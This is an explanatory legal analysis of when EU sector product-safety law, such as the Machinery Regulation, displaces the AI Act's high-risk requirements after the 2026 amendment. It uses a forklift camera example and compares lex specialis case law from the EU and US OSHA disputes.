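# When Sector Safety Law Should Displace General AI Obligations

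## What are sector safety law and general AI law, and why do they overlap?

Sector safety law governs the safety of one kind of product or activity, such as machinery, medical devices or aviation. General AI law, also called horizontal law, applies to AI systems in every sector. Its main example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended it. The two kinds of law overlap when a manufacturer puts an AI system into a product already covered by a sector safety law, because both can apply to the same component. Legislators must then decide whether the manufacturer has to satisfy both in full or whether one displaces the other. Displacement means that a rule of one law ceases to apply, wholly or in part, because the other law covers the matter.

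A forklift truck may have a camera on its mast and software that applies the brakes when it detects a person in the truck's path. Developers train the software on warehouse images in which they have marked the people, until its output matches the marks. Engineers call this a learned system because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The forklift is a machine, so machinery law covers all of it, including the camera and software. The software is also an AI system, so the AI Act covers it too.

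### How a forklift reaches the market

The EU regulates machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods under a common framework, the New Legislative Framework. Legislators set essential requirements, which state the safety results a product must achieve but give no technical detail. For example, Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, requires manufacturers to design control systems so that a fault in the hardware or the logic does not create a hazard, but lets them choose how to do so.

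European standards bodies set out the technical detail in harmonised standards, which they write at the request of the European Commission. Manufacturers may prove safety in some other way, but most follow the standards because a product that meets one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. This presumption of conformity can be rebutted.

Before a product is sold, it goes through conformity assessment, the check that it meets the law. Who carries out the check depends mostly on the product's risk. EU product laws draw on a set of procedures, modules A to H, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes how they differ. Under module A, which is for simple products that pose little risk to the public, the manufacturer checks its own product. Under module B, a notified body (an outside organisation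 designated by a state) examines the design, and a further module covers production. Under modules G and H, the notified body is involved in both design and production. Some laws, including the Machinery Regulation, also let manufacturers of certain products check their own work, but only if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements.

The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the truck. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the truck meets the EU laws that call for it, though buyers often mistake it for official approval. With the marking, the truck may be sold anywhere in the EU. National authorities carry out market surveillance once products are on sale. Their inspectors test products or ask for the paperwork, and can order dangerous ones off the market.

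Unlike the forklift's manufacturer, an aircraft manufacturer needs a government's permission to sell its product. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency examines an airliner's design and issues a type certificate for it, and a national authority certifies each aircraft as airworthy before it flies. The companies that build and maintain aircraft need approvals too. Airliners do not carry a CE marking, and their manufacturers cannot choose among conformity assessment modules. A cockpit camera system based on machine learning would therefore need a public authority's approval as part of the aircraft.

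### When the AI Act treats the camera as high-risk

The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements, short of outright prohibition, for high-risk AI systems. For products the test is in Article 6(1), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces. It has two conditions, and a system must meet both:

1. The system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that one of the laws in Annex I of the Act covers.
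2. That law requires a third-party conformity assessment for the product.

A safety component is a part that serves a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Since July 2026, the definition has also specified that a part serves a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The forklift's camera easily qualifies. The examples in the European Commission's draft include a nearly identical device, a vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and triggers a safe stop.

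Other software on the same truck may not be a safety component. A program that plans routes to save battery power, for example, has no safety function. But the effects of failure count as well as purpose. The draft guidelines give the example of software that tunes combustion in household gas appliances. Its maker may describe it only as a way to improve efficiency, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. The forklift's manufacturer therefore gains little by selling the camera as a convenience for drivers. The amended Article 6 excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

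The second condition depends on machinery law. The Machinery Regulation lists machinery and components that need outside assessment, some always and others unless the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. If a supplier sells the camera system separately, it comes under the entry for protective devices that detect people. If the forklift's manufacturer builds it in, the relevant entry covers machinery with embedded safety systems whose "self-evolving" behaviour relies on machine learning. Lawyers can dispute whether that phrase covers a model whose parameters the manufacturer froze before sale. The discussion below treats the camera as high-risk.

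A manufacturer that uses harmonised standards to avoid a notified body does not take its AI system out of the high-risk class. The European Union's amending regulation now states explicitly that the high-risk label does not force the manufacturer to hire a notified body where the sector law leaves the choice open.

The test also makes Article 6(1) depend on sector law, because the article covers a product only if a sector law requires a third party to assess it. If legislators dropped that requirement for a class of machine, the AI systems inside it would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), without any amendment to the AI Act.

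### What high-risk status requires

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements. They refer to the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name) and the deployer (the business that uses it).

| Article | Requirement | For the forklift's camera |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider must identify, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life | The provider lists the ways the camera could miss a person and revisits the list when customers report near misses |
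| 10, data governance | Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative | The images include night shifts and people who crouch or carry boxes |
| 11, technical documentation | The provider must keep a file that shows authorities how the system complies | The file covers the design, the data and the test results |
| 12, logging | The system must record events automatically | The truck stores each detection and each braking |
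| 13, transparency | The provider must give deployers clear instructions, including the system's limits | The manual gives the distance and light level below which detection becomes unreliable |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system while it runs | The driver can see that the camera has failed and can take over |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system must perform consistently and withstand errors and attacks | The manual gives the detection rate, and the truck slows down if the image goes dark |

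Several of these requirements have a counterpart in machinery law, which has long required risk assessment, a technical file and instructions, but the two differ in what the provider has to examine. Article 9, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. That wording suits a component that will always miss some of the people in front of it, so the sensible question is what fraction it may miss.

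The articles do not settle that question. They require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and data that are "sufficiently representative", and leave the numbers to the provider and to harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the others were still in preparation.

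### Section A, Section B and the starting date

Whether Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act bind the manufacturer directly depends on which section of Annex I lists the sector law. Section A lists CE-marking product laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. For these products the AI Act's requirements apply directly, and the assessor checks them as part of the ordinary conformity assessment. Section B lists laws on aviation, cars, agricultural vehicles, ships' equipment and railways. An AI system in one of these products can still be high-risk, but Articles 9 to 15 bind the manufacturer only through the sector's own rules, once the Commission has incorporated them.

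The European Union's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the forklift now falls under Section B. The Commission must now use delegated acts to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Delegated acts are binding measures that either of the EU's two legislators, the European Parliament and the Council, can block. This is one of several legal forms of displacement.

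The high-risk rules for products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided, and the machinery requirements must apply by the same day. The legislators' reasons for the delay included the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Until that date, AI law does not require a manufacturer to meet any of the requirements in the table before selling the forklift, but machinery law still applies.

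### Why add AI law to a product that already has a safety law?

Safety engineers traditionally ask what happens when a part breaks. For example, they cut the cable to a truck's sensor and check that the truck stops. A learned system can fail even when every part works, and two kinds of such failure come up often in debates over sector law.

The first is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system and those in which customers use it. Suppose the forklift's developers took their images in bright, dry warehouses where staff wear orange vests. A customer then buys the truck for a cold store, where mist hangs in the aisles and workers wear hooded white suits. The system misses people there, even though the camera is intact and the software is the same version that passed its tests.

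Emergent behaviour is behaviour that the developer neither specified nor foresaw and that appears after training, at scale or in interaction. Suppose two of these trucks meet at a crossing. Each truck's camera detects the other driver as a person, and the truck brakes. Both drivers edge forward and both trucks brake again. In a warehouse with forty trucks, this causes a series of jams that block the fire exits. Each truck does what its developers trained it to do, but the fleet creates a hazard that a test of a single truck would not reveal.

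Article 15 addresses both problems, although it uses neither term. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise within the system or its environment, particularly from interaction with people or other systems.

In recital 37 of the 2026 regulation, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons, the legislators explained how they saw the division between the two kinds of law. The recital lists the risks "inherent to AI systems" that the high-risk requirements are meant to address: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack by third parties, and lack of transparency. Because the AI Act addresses these risks, according to the recital, it complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". On this view, machinery law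 covers parts such as the brakes and the mast, while AI law covers failures of the trained model. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the same justification more bluntly, calling existing legislation "insufficient" for the specific challenges that AI may bring.

Manufacturers object that in practice they must assess, test and document one product under two laws, with two sets of standards and possibly two groups of assessors. They also say that the cost is hardest on small firms and adds little safety where the sector law already covers the hazard.

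The AI Act lets a manufacturer with a risk management procedure under another EU law fold the Article 9 work into it, and a similar rule covers quality management. The legislators judged this insufficient for machinery. Recital 42 of the European Union's amending regulation concedes that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act "might lead to overlaps", although recital 37 states that the AI Act duplicates nothing. The two statements are compatible if recital 37 is about hazards and recital 42 is about procedure. A camera that fails to detect people in white suits is a different problem from a worn brake pad, but both laws require the manufacturer to write a risk assessment, compile a technical file and prepare for a conformity assessment. Merging the procedures removes the duplication that manufacturers complain about, but it is safe only if someone still checks for AI-specific hazards such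 as the camera's failure to detect people in white suits.

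## In what ways can sector law displace the EU AI Act?

A sector law can displace the AI Act's high-risk requirements only if they apply to the product. For most products, that depends on whether the AI system inside is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the definition of that term and moved machinery to Section B.

### The narrower definition of a safety component

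The legislators changed two provisions, Article 3(14) and Article 6. The definition in Article 3(14) depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider determines, according to recital 7. In Article 6, paragraph 1a excludes functions for convenience, performance optimisation, automation and quality control, and paragraph 1b makes an exception for dangerous failures. Under paragraph 1c, a product does not count if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. A wireless speaker, for example, may need assessment by a notified body only because it could disturb other radio equipment. In that case, its AI software is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

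Cyprus, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, had wanted to change only the definition of a safety component. It argued in the Council's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note of 17 April, that keeping all the conditions in one place would avoid "any double reading". The adopted text does allow a double reading. Suppose an error in software that plans the routes of warehouse robots could crush stock but could not hurt anyone. The definition includes danger to property, so the software looks like a safety component. Paragraph 1a excludes it as performance optimisation, and paragraph 1b brings back only systems that endanger health and safety. The exclusion probably prevails, since the legislators wrote it to apply throughout the Act, but a manufacturer cannot be sure.

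The duties that the Act reserves for high-risk product components do not apply to a system outside the definition, and this exemption requires no finding that sector law protects people equally well. Sector law still applies to the system in full, as do the AI Act rules that do not depend on high-risk status, such as the prohibitions in Article 5. The Council's presidency said the change was meant to "clearly reduce the number of AI systems" with high-risk status. For many manufacturers, it may matter more than any of the forms of displacement below.

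### Four forms of displacement

Once a system is high-risk, sector law can displace the AI Act in four ways. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Form | What still applies from the AI Act | Who decides | If the sector law has a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing in Section B, Article 2(2) | Almost nothing directly | The legislators, who amend Annex I; the Commission then adds AI rules to sector law | The gap stays until someone amends the sector rules |
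| Limitation, Article 2(13) | Everything the Commission has not limited | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The AI Act requirement continues to apply on that point |
| Deemed compliance, Article 42(3) | Everything except cybersecurity | The legislators; the manufacturer must show that it meets the conditions | Article 15 covers whatever the manufacturer's declaration leaves out |
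| Merged procedures, Articles 8(2), 9(10), 17(3) and 43(3) | Everything | Mostly the manufacturer | The AI Act fills it |

### Listing in Section B

Under Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to a high-risk system in a Section B product. Article 6(1) classifies the system as high-risk. Article 60a lets member states allow manufacturers to test it in real-world conditions before sale. Articles 102 to 110 amend other EU laws, including those on cars, trains and aircraft. Article 111 covers systems already on the market, and Article 112 covers reviews of the Act. Three further articles, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised programmes for testing new systems), apply once the sector law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. None of these provisions requires the forklift's manufacturer to do anything about how well its camera detects people.

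The duties surrounding Articles 9 to 15 no longer apply either. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Article 26, which covers deployers, would have required the warehouse operator to assign a trained person to oversee the camera, to keep its logs and to tell workers about the system before using it. The operator must still follow workplace safety law, but that law has no equivalent list for AI. Article 77, which also no longer applies, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority.

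Read literally, Article 2(2) covers only high-risk systems. Oddly, this means that a harmless AI system in a car is still subject to the Act's general rules, including the prohibitions in Article 5, but the system that controls the brakes is not.

Section B works only if the Commission writes AI rules into the sector law, and the instructions it has been given vary in strength. For aircraft, it must take the high-risk requirements "into account", which leaves it free to conclude that some of them do not suit the sector. For machinery, its delegated acts must ensure that the requirements "are reflected", and the protection must be consistent with the AI Act. The machinery instruction also covers quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but not the deployer's duties.

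The AI Act does not apply again if the Commission adopts the new delegated acts late or leaves something out of them. In recital 42 the legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid a "legal gap" for machinery, but they relied on a deadline of 2 August 2028 and provided no fallback. If the delegated acts were not in place by then, a forklift sold after that date would have to meet only the Machinery Regulation as it stands.

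### Limits under Article 2(13)

Article 2(13) applies to products that remain in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. It allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 on two conditions. The sector law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act requirement does, and the limit must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The legislators did not define "equivalent" protection, so the Commission has to work out how to compare the two laws.

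Suppose a lift manufacturer installs a camera that holds the doors open when it detects someone in the doorway. If lift law required tests of the detection rate as strict as those under Article 15, the Commission could limit that part of Article 15 for such cameras. Article 10, on training data, would still apply unless lift law matched it too. The Commission's act must specify the systems, the requirements, the conditions and the extent of the limit, so the manufacturer cannot decide for itself that complying with lift law is enough.

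Articles 17 to 25 cover the provider's quality management, record-keeping and corrective action, and the duties of importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. Article 2(13) does not extend to Article 26, so the owner of the lift keeps its duties as deployer. It does not extend to Articles 72 and 73 either, so the manufacturer must monitor the camera after sale and report serious incidents whatever the Commission decides. The prohibitions, the conformity assessment and the powers of rights authorities also remain. The Commission cannot use Article 2(13) for Section B products or for the stand-alone high-risk uses in Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants.

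The Commission must adopt the acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An act adopted on the last day might therefore not take effect until February 2028, six months before the high-risk rules for products start. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft. The law requires the Commission to adopt acts but allows limits only where both conditions hold, so it is unclear what the Commission would have to adopt if it found no equivalent sector rule.

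The final regulation has the Commission use delegated acts, although Bracy, in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, reported that it would use implementing acts. The Council's presidency had proposed implementing acts in April, but the compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), dated 13 May, already referred to delegated acts. The difference matters because Parliament can veto delegated acts but not implementing acts, which a committee of national officials supervises. Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

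The legislators did not provide for a sector law that later becomes weaker. A limit under Article 2(13) does not lapse on its own, so the Commission would presumably have to amend the act that set it. This question may first arise with medical devices, because the EU is revising the law that covers them.

### Deemed compliance and merged procedures

Deemed compliance means that a manufacturer satisfies part of the AI Act by satisfying another law. Article 42(3) applies this to cybersecurity. If a high-risk system meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, authorities must treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply. According to recital 19, legislators copied this existing rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The Cyber Resilience Act covers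 products with digital elements in general, so it is not a sector law, but legislators could use the same technique with one.

Deeming is stronger than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, because evidence about the product does not rebut it. An authority that doubts the result has to show that the manufacturer did not meet the conditions. One condition is that the rule applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the Article 15 requirements, which limits the damage from a gap. This matters for learned systems, which attackers can fool without breaking into them. For example, a pattern printed on a jacket might stop the lift camera from detecting the wearer. A declaration limited to passwords, updates and network access would not cover that attack, so Article 15 would still apply to it.

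Merged procedures leave every requirement in force and change only how the manufacturer proves compliance. Under Article 8(2), the manufacturer of a Section A product can put its AI tests and documents into the file that sector law already requires. Articles 9(10) and 17(3), mentioned earlier, cover risk and quality management, and Article 43(3) provides for the single conformity assessment. The Council's presidency wrote in its April note that companies were too uncertain about how to apply the existing provisions to rely on them. The Commission must therefore publish guidelines by 1 August 2027.

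Under Article 43(3), Section A manufacturers may assess their own products only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. If the missing standards are not available by August 2028, a toy manufacturer that has always checked its own toys will need a notified body for any toy with a high-risk AI system.

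### How the 2026 compromise came about

The reform began with the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025. The Commission mainly wanted to postpone the high-risk rules until standards were ready. It did not propose to move any sector law from Section A to Section B. It promised to address overlaps through guidelines, including a set on machinery, and some small clarifications.

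Parliament went much further, adopting a negotiating position in March 2026 that abolished Section A and moved all its laws to Section B. In its April note, the Council recorded "no support" for this among national governments and warned that the sectors concerned would be "largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future. The presidency instead offered a package containing an early version of Article 2(13), guidelines and the narrower definition of a safety component. It also asked governments how far they would go if Parliament refused. The biggest concession among its four options was to move some sector laws, such as the Machinery Regulation, to Section B.

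The two sides met on 28 April and failed to agree after 12 hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). They had already agreed on the postponement. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* cites an MLex report that the talks broke down at about two in the morning over the move from Section A to Section B. Germany supported Parliament, according to Conventus Law. Parliament accused the Council of being unwilling to compromise, according to Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, complained that European companies that had prepared for the rules now faced "regulatory chaos". Without an agreement by 2 August, the first high-risk rules would have started on their original date.

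Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. It closely followed the Council's most generous option, with only machinery moving to Section B. Parliament also got a stronger Article 2(13) than the one in the presidency's April note, which covered only Articles 9 to 15 and only allowed the Commission to act. The final article adds Articles 17 to 25 and a deadline. The European Parliament approved the regulation in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

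### The case for displacement

Manufacturers that object to working under two laws want a single rulebook. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, made the broadest version of this demand, promising company heads that he would try, where possible, to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket". Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, defended the deal as a way to "remove overlaps". Bracy quotes others who thought it too modest. The technology trade group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the machinery move but called the outcome a missed opportunity for medical devices, and Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, thought the steps too minor to solve the structural problems in EU digital law.

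Supporters can also argue that sector regulators have more relevant expertise. Lift inspectors know how people get hurt in lifts, so they are better placed than the drafters of a general law to decide what detection rate a door camera needs, which Article 15 does not specify. The legislators accepted this reasoning for aviation. Under Recital 44, the Commission should respect the sector's technical and regulatory "specificities" and not interfere with its existing authorities. The argument is weaker for the hazards of learned systems than for those of the product, because a lift inspector may have no more experience with learned systems than anyone else.

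DIGITALEUROPE argues that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized firms or start-ups, which will face overlapping duties under two laws. Little public evidence shows how much money displacement would save them. The Commission estimated that its November proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million, but that proposal included neither the machinery move nor Article 2(13). The Commission also did not prepare an impact assessment for it, because it considered the amendments technical.

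Whether displacement is the right response to the cost of compliance depends on where that cost comes from. If it comes from duplicated risk assessments, merging the procedures can reduce it. But if it comes from collecting more representative images or logging each detection, the sector law may not require that work at all. Displacement would then save money by removing a safeguard, unless the sector law added it. Some critics of the Act would accept that. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real".

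### The case against displacement

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain made the fullest case against displacement in *Simplification Without Deregulation*, an informal paper circulated during the negotiations. They opposed both the transfer to Section B and any clause that would treat the AI Act as satisfied whenever a sector law pursues "the same objectives". Two laws can both aim at product safety, they wrote, and still require very different things. They also argued that legislators had not designed any of the sector laws to deal with training data, adversarial attacks, bias or human oversight of AI. That claim is too broad for machinery, since the 2023 Machinery Regulation already mentions machine learning. But their comparison of that regulation with the AI Act found specific gaps. For example, Article 17 of the AI Act makes data governance part of quality management, and the Machinery Regulation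 has no such rule. The legislators later told the Commission to reflect Article 17 in the machinery rules, which suggests that they took the objection seriously.

The three governments also objected that the two sections of Annex I rely on different kinds of supervision. In most Section B sectors, a public authority approves the product before sale, so it gets an independent check even if the AI rules are limited. Many Section A manufacturers assess their own products. Machinery has moved to Section B but kept its old system of assessment, so the AI Act no longer applies directly to a forklift, even though a forklift does not need a type certificate as an airliner does.

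Protection also becomes uneven. One supplier could sell the same person-detecting camera for lifts and for forklifts. When the camera is used in a lift, the building owner has duties as a deployer and an equality authority can ask for the documentation, but neither applies when it is used in a forklift. The three governments feared that companies would seek the least demanding route, and that each sector would need its own AI standards, which would worsen the delays that had justified the reform. The legislators partly addressed the standards problem by letting machinery manufacturers rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own.

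The governments proposed simplifying the rules through bridging standards, joint guidelines and a single application for bodies that want to assess products under both laws. The adopted regulation contains versions of all of these, so opponents of displacement got much of what they asked for. But BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, said the deal removes critical systems from the rules and allows "future delegated acts that could undermine current safeguards".

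The Act's protections for fundamental rights are the hardest part for sector law to replace, because product laws deal mainly with health and safety. Suppose the lift camera detects 99.9% of passengers but misses wheelchair users far more often. It could still pass a sector test of the overall rate. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for such bias, and Article 9 requires it to assess risks to rights as well as to safety. The Council's presidency thought assessing risks to rights could be excessive for some products and suggested in April that fundamental rights might not be relevant to machinery. It proposed stating in Article 9 that providers need not identify risks that a system manifestly does not pose. The legislators left this out, so Section A manufacturers must still consider risks to rights unless the Commission limits the duty under Article 2(13).

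## What do courts do when a specific law and a general law both apply?

Lawyers on both sides of such disputes cite *lex specialis*, the principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one when the two conflict. If a company cannot obey both rules, a court applies the specific one, on the assumption that lawmakers who dealt with the narrow case meant their rule to govern it. If the company can obey both, it normally has to. For example, a forklift manufacturer can meet both a rule that its truck stop within two metres and a rule that its camera system be trained on representative images, so the two rules do not conflict.

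Lawmakers can depart from this default by including a clause on how two laws relate. Under some clauses, the general law gives way only if it conflicts with the specific one. Under others, it gives way as soon as a specific law deals with the subject. Courts have followed the wording closely, so a ruling on one clause may not show how a court would read another.

### SIM cards and the meaning of "conflict"

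In March 2012 the Italian competition authority fined two mobile operators, Wind (€200,000) and Vodafone (€250,000). They had sold SIM cards with voicemail and internet browsing already switched on, and charged for any use, without properly telling buyers about the services or their cost. Some phones went online without their owners' knowledge. The authority relied on national rules that implement the EU's general consumer law on unfair commercial practices, Directive 2005/29/EC.

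A regional court annulled the fines in 2013. It held that telecoms law, as the specific law, gave the power to punish to the communications regulator instead. The dispute reached Italy's highest administrative court. Under Article 3(4) of the directive, other EU rules on specific aspects of unfair practices prevail "in the case of conflict". The Italian court asked the EU's judges whether the two sets of rules had to contradict each other outright or only differ.

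In *Wind Tre* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union took the strict view that a conflict exists only if the specific rules leave companies no discretion and impose duties that are incompatible with the general ones. "A mere disparity or simple difference" is not enough. Telecoms law required operators to put certain information in their contracts, but it had no rule on charging for services that nobody ordered, and it expressly left consumer law unaffected. The Court therefore found no conflict, and Italy could let the competition authority alone punish such practices.

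The operators would probably have lost under a looser test too, because telecoms law did not regulate the practice. The Court also repeated an older test, under which the directive applies only where no specific EU provision regulates the same aspect. That test would displace the general law more often, since a specific rule can cover a point without contradicting the general law. The Court did not reconcile the two tests, which leaves some room for argument in a sector that has such a rule.

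### Radio equipment and leaking sewers

In EU product safety law, specific rules can displace general ones even when the two do not conflict. Under Article 1(2) of the General Product Safety Directive, 2001/95/EC, the general rules applied only where no specific EU provision with the same objective governed the product. If specific safety requirements existed, the directive covered only the risks they left out. Regulation (EU) 2023/988, which replaced the directive in December 2024, kept this approach.

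A retailer benefited from the clause in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Lidl Magyarorszag* (2009). Lidl sold a radio device in Hungary whose Belgian manufacturer had affixed the CE marking and signed a declaration of conformity. The Hungarian communications authority treated Lidl as the manufacturer and banned sales until it produced a declaration under Hungarian law. The judges held that Hungary could not demand a second declaration, because the radio equipment directive already dealt with declarations of conformity and the general directive's definition of a producer therefore did not apply to that question.

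The ruling concerned paperwork, but its reasoning could extend to hazards because the radio equipment directive also required protection of the health and safety of "the user and any other person". That requirement arguably covers every way a device can hurt someone, in which case the general law would add very little.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied a more demanding test in *Thames Water Utilities* (2007). An older waste directive, 75/442/EEC, excluded waste water "already covered by other legislation", and the case concerned whether this exclusion applied to sewage that had leaked from Thames Water's pipes. The Court held that leaked sewage was waste even if the leak was accidental. According to the summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, other legislation displaced the directive only if it had precise provisions on managing the waste and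 protected at least as well as the directive did. The EU's waste water directive did not meet this test.

The phrase "already covered" does not specify a level of protection, so the judges added that condition themselves. They did not decide whether British water law met it, so the High Court in London then had to compare the two regimes in *Thames Water Utilities Ltd v Water Services Regulation Authority*.

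### American workplaces

Congress chose different wording for the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the general US law on safety at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it in almost every private workplace. Under section 4(b)(1), the Act does not apply to working conditions for which other federal agencies "exercise statutory authority" over safety or health. Whether this exemption applies depends on what the other agency has done and how much the term "working conditions" covers. The other agency's rules need not conflict with OSHA's or protect workers equally well.

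The Federal Railroad Administration had issued rules on some operating equipment and on accident reports, and in the 1970s railway companies argued that any such rule exempted their whole industry from OSHA regulation. In *Southern Pacific Transportation Company v. Usery* (1976), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. The judges pointed out that, under the companies' theory, a duty to report accidents would displace standards meant to prevent them. The Fourth Circuit had already reached the same result, and a third appeals court agreed in *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Com'n*.

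These courts did not agree on what should replace the industry-wide reading. The Fourth Circuit defined a working condition as the area in which an employee usually works. Other judges, supported by the Labor Department, looked at the particular hazard. The Fifth Circuit thought the answer depended on how the sector regulator framed its own rules. If the railroad regulator dealt comprehensively with fire protection, it would displace all of OSHA's fire rules, even on details it had left out. But if it regulated only portable fire extinguishers, OSHA's standards on fire alarms would still apply. The regulator could also displace a rule by formally deciding that a matter should go unregulated, but not by announcing that it was considering new rules.

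### The explosion on Rig 52

Mallard Bay Drilling operated barges that explored for oil and gas. In June 1997 one of them, Rig 52, had nearly finished drilling a well more than two miles deep in Louisiana's waters when gas leaked and exploded, killing four of the crew and injuring two. The Coast Guard limited its investigation to "purely vessel issues" because it did not regulate drilling in state waters and lacked the expertise to analyse the failure of a well.

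Relying largely on the Coast Guard's information, OSHA cited the company for failing to evacuate the crew promptly, plan for emergencies and train people for them, and fined it $4,410 for each of the three violations. The company did not deny the violations but argued that only the Coast Guard could regulate safety on vessels in navigable waters. In *Mallard Bay Drilling v. Herman* (2000), the Fifth Circuit agreed. The ruling came close to an industry-wide exemption for seamen, although the same court had earlier refused to give railways an industry-wide exemption.

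In *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Section 4(b)(1) requires the other agency to "exercise" its authority, so authority it has not used does not displace OSHA. The exemption also covers only conditions "with respect to which" the agency has acted, so a few rules on one subject do not exclude OSHA from others. The Coast Guard had rules for vessels like Rig 52 on life preservers, fire extinguishers and engine ventilation, but none on the dangers of drilling from such barges in inland waters. The company's lawyer had accepted at the hearing that, on his reading, a Coast Guard rule on toilets alone would have excluded OSHA from the rig.

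An agency can also exercise its authority by taking charge of a whole category. The Coast Guard comprehensively regulates 14 types of "inspected" vessel, and in a 1983 memorandum OSHA accepted that it could not enforce its rules for seamen aboard them, even on matters that no Coast Guard rule addresses. Nobody disputed this before the Supreme Court. A seaman on an inspected vessel may therefore face a hazard that neither agency has a specific rule for, although the Court objected to that kind of gap on Rig 52. Presumably the difference is that a regulator with comprehensive control has at least accepted responsibility for the vessel.

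In both disputes, the sector regulators sided with OSHA. The Coast Guard's chief counsel is listed on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Petitioner*, which argued OSHA's case. The Transportation Department, which oversees the railroad regulator, had warned that an industry exemption "would leave wide gaps in coverage", according to *Southern Pacific Transportation Company* from OSHRC, the commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations. The companies, not the regulators, wanted the sector regulator to have sole charge of matters that it did not regulate.

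The Supreme Court did not decide whether a working condition means an area or a hazard, because the Coast Guard had regulated neither on Rig 52. Ogletree Deakins, an American employment law firm, describes the ruling as requiring a "hazard-by-hazard inquiry", but the justices did not go that far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024), OSHRC in practice asks whether another federal workplace safety law covers the employer, and whether the agency in charge has applied it to the conditions in question. In 2011 OSHRC held that a Navy safety guideline for construction work did not displace OSHA's rules, because the guideline had never been codified as law.

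### Would a rule on braking displace a rule on data?

Suppose machinery law required the forklift to stop within two metres of detecting a person but had no rule on how the manufacturer trains the camera. The general AI law requires representative training data. If legislators had left open how the two laws relate, a court would have to decide whether the data requirement still applied, and the answer would depend on which test the court borrowed.

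| Test | Does the braking rule displace the data rule? |
|---|---|
| Strict conflict, as in *Wind Tre* | No. The manufacturer can obey both |
| Same objective or risk, as in *Lidl* | It depends on how broadly the court describes the risk |
| Precise rules and equivalent protection, as in *Thames Water* | No. The braking rule contains nothing about data |
| Hazard by hazard | Probably not, if failing to notice a person is a separate hazard |
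| Area of work | Possibly, if the court treats the warehouse floor as one working condition |
| Whole industry | Yes, and so would a rule on the horn |

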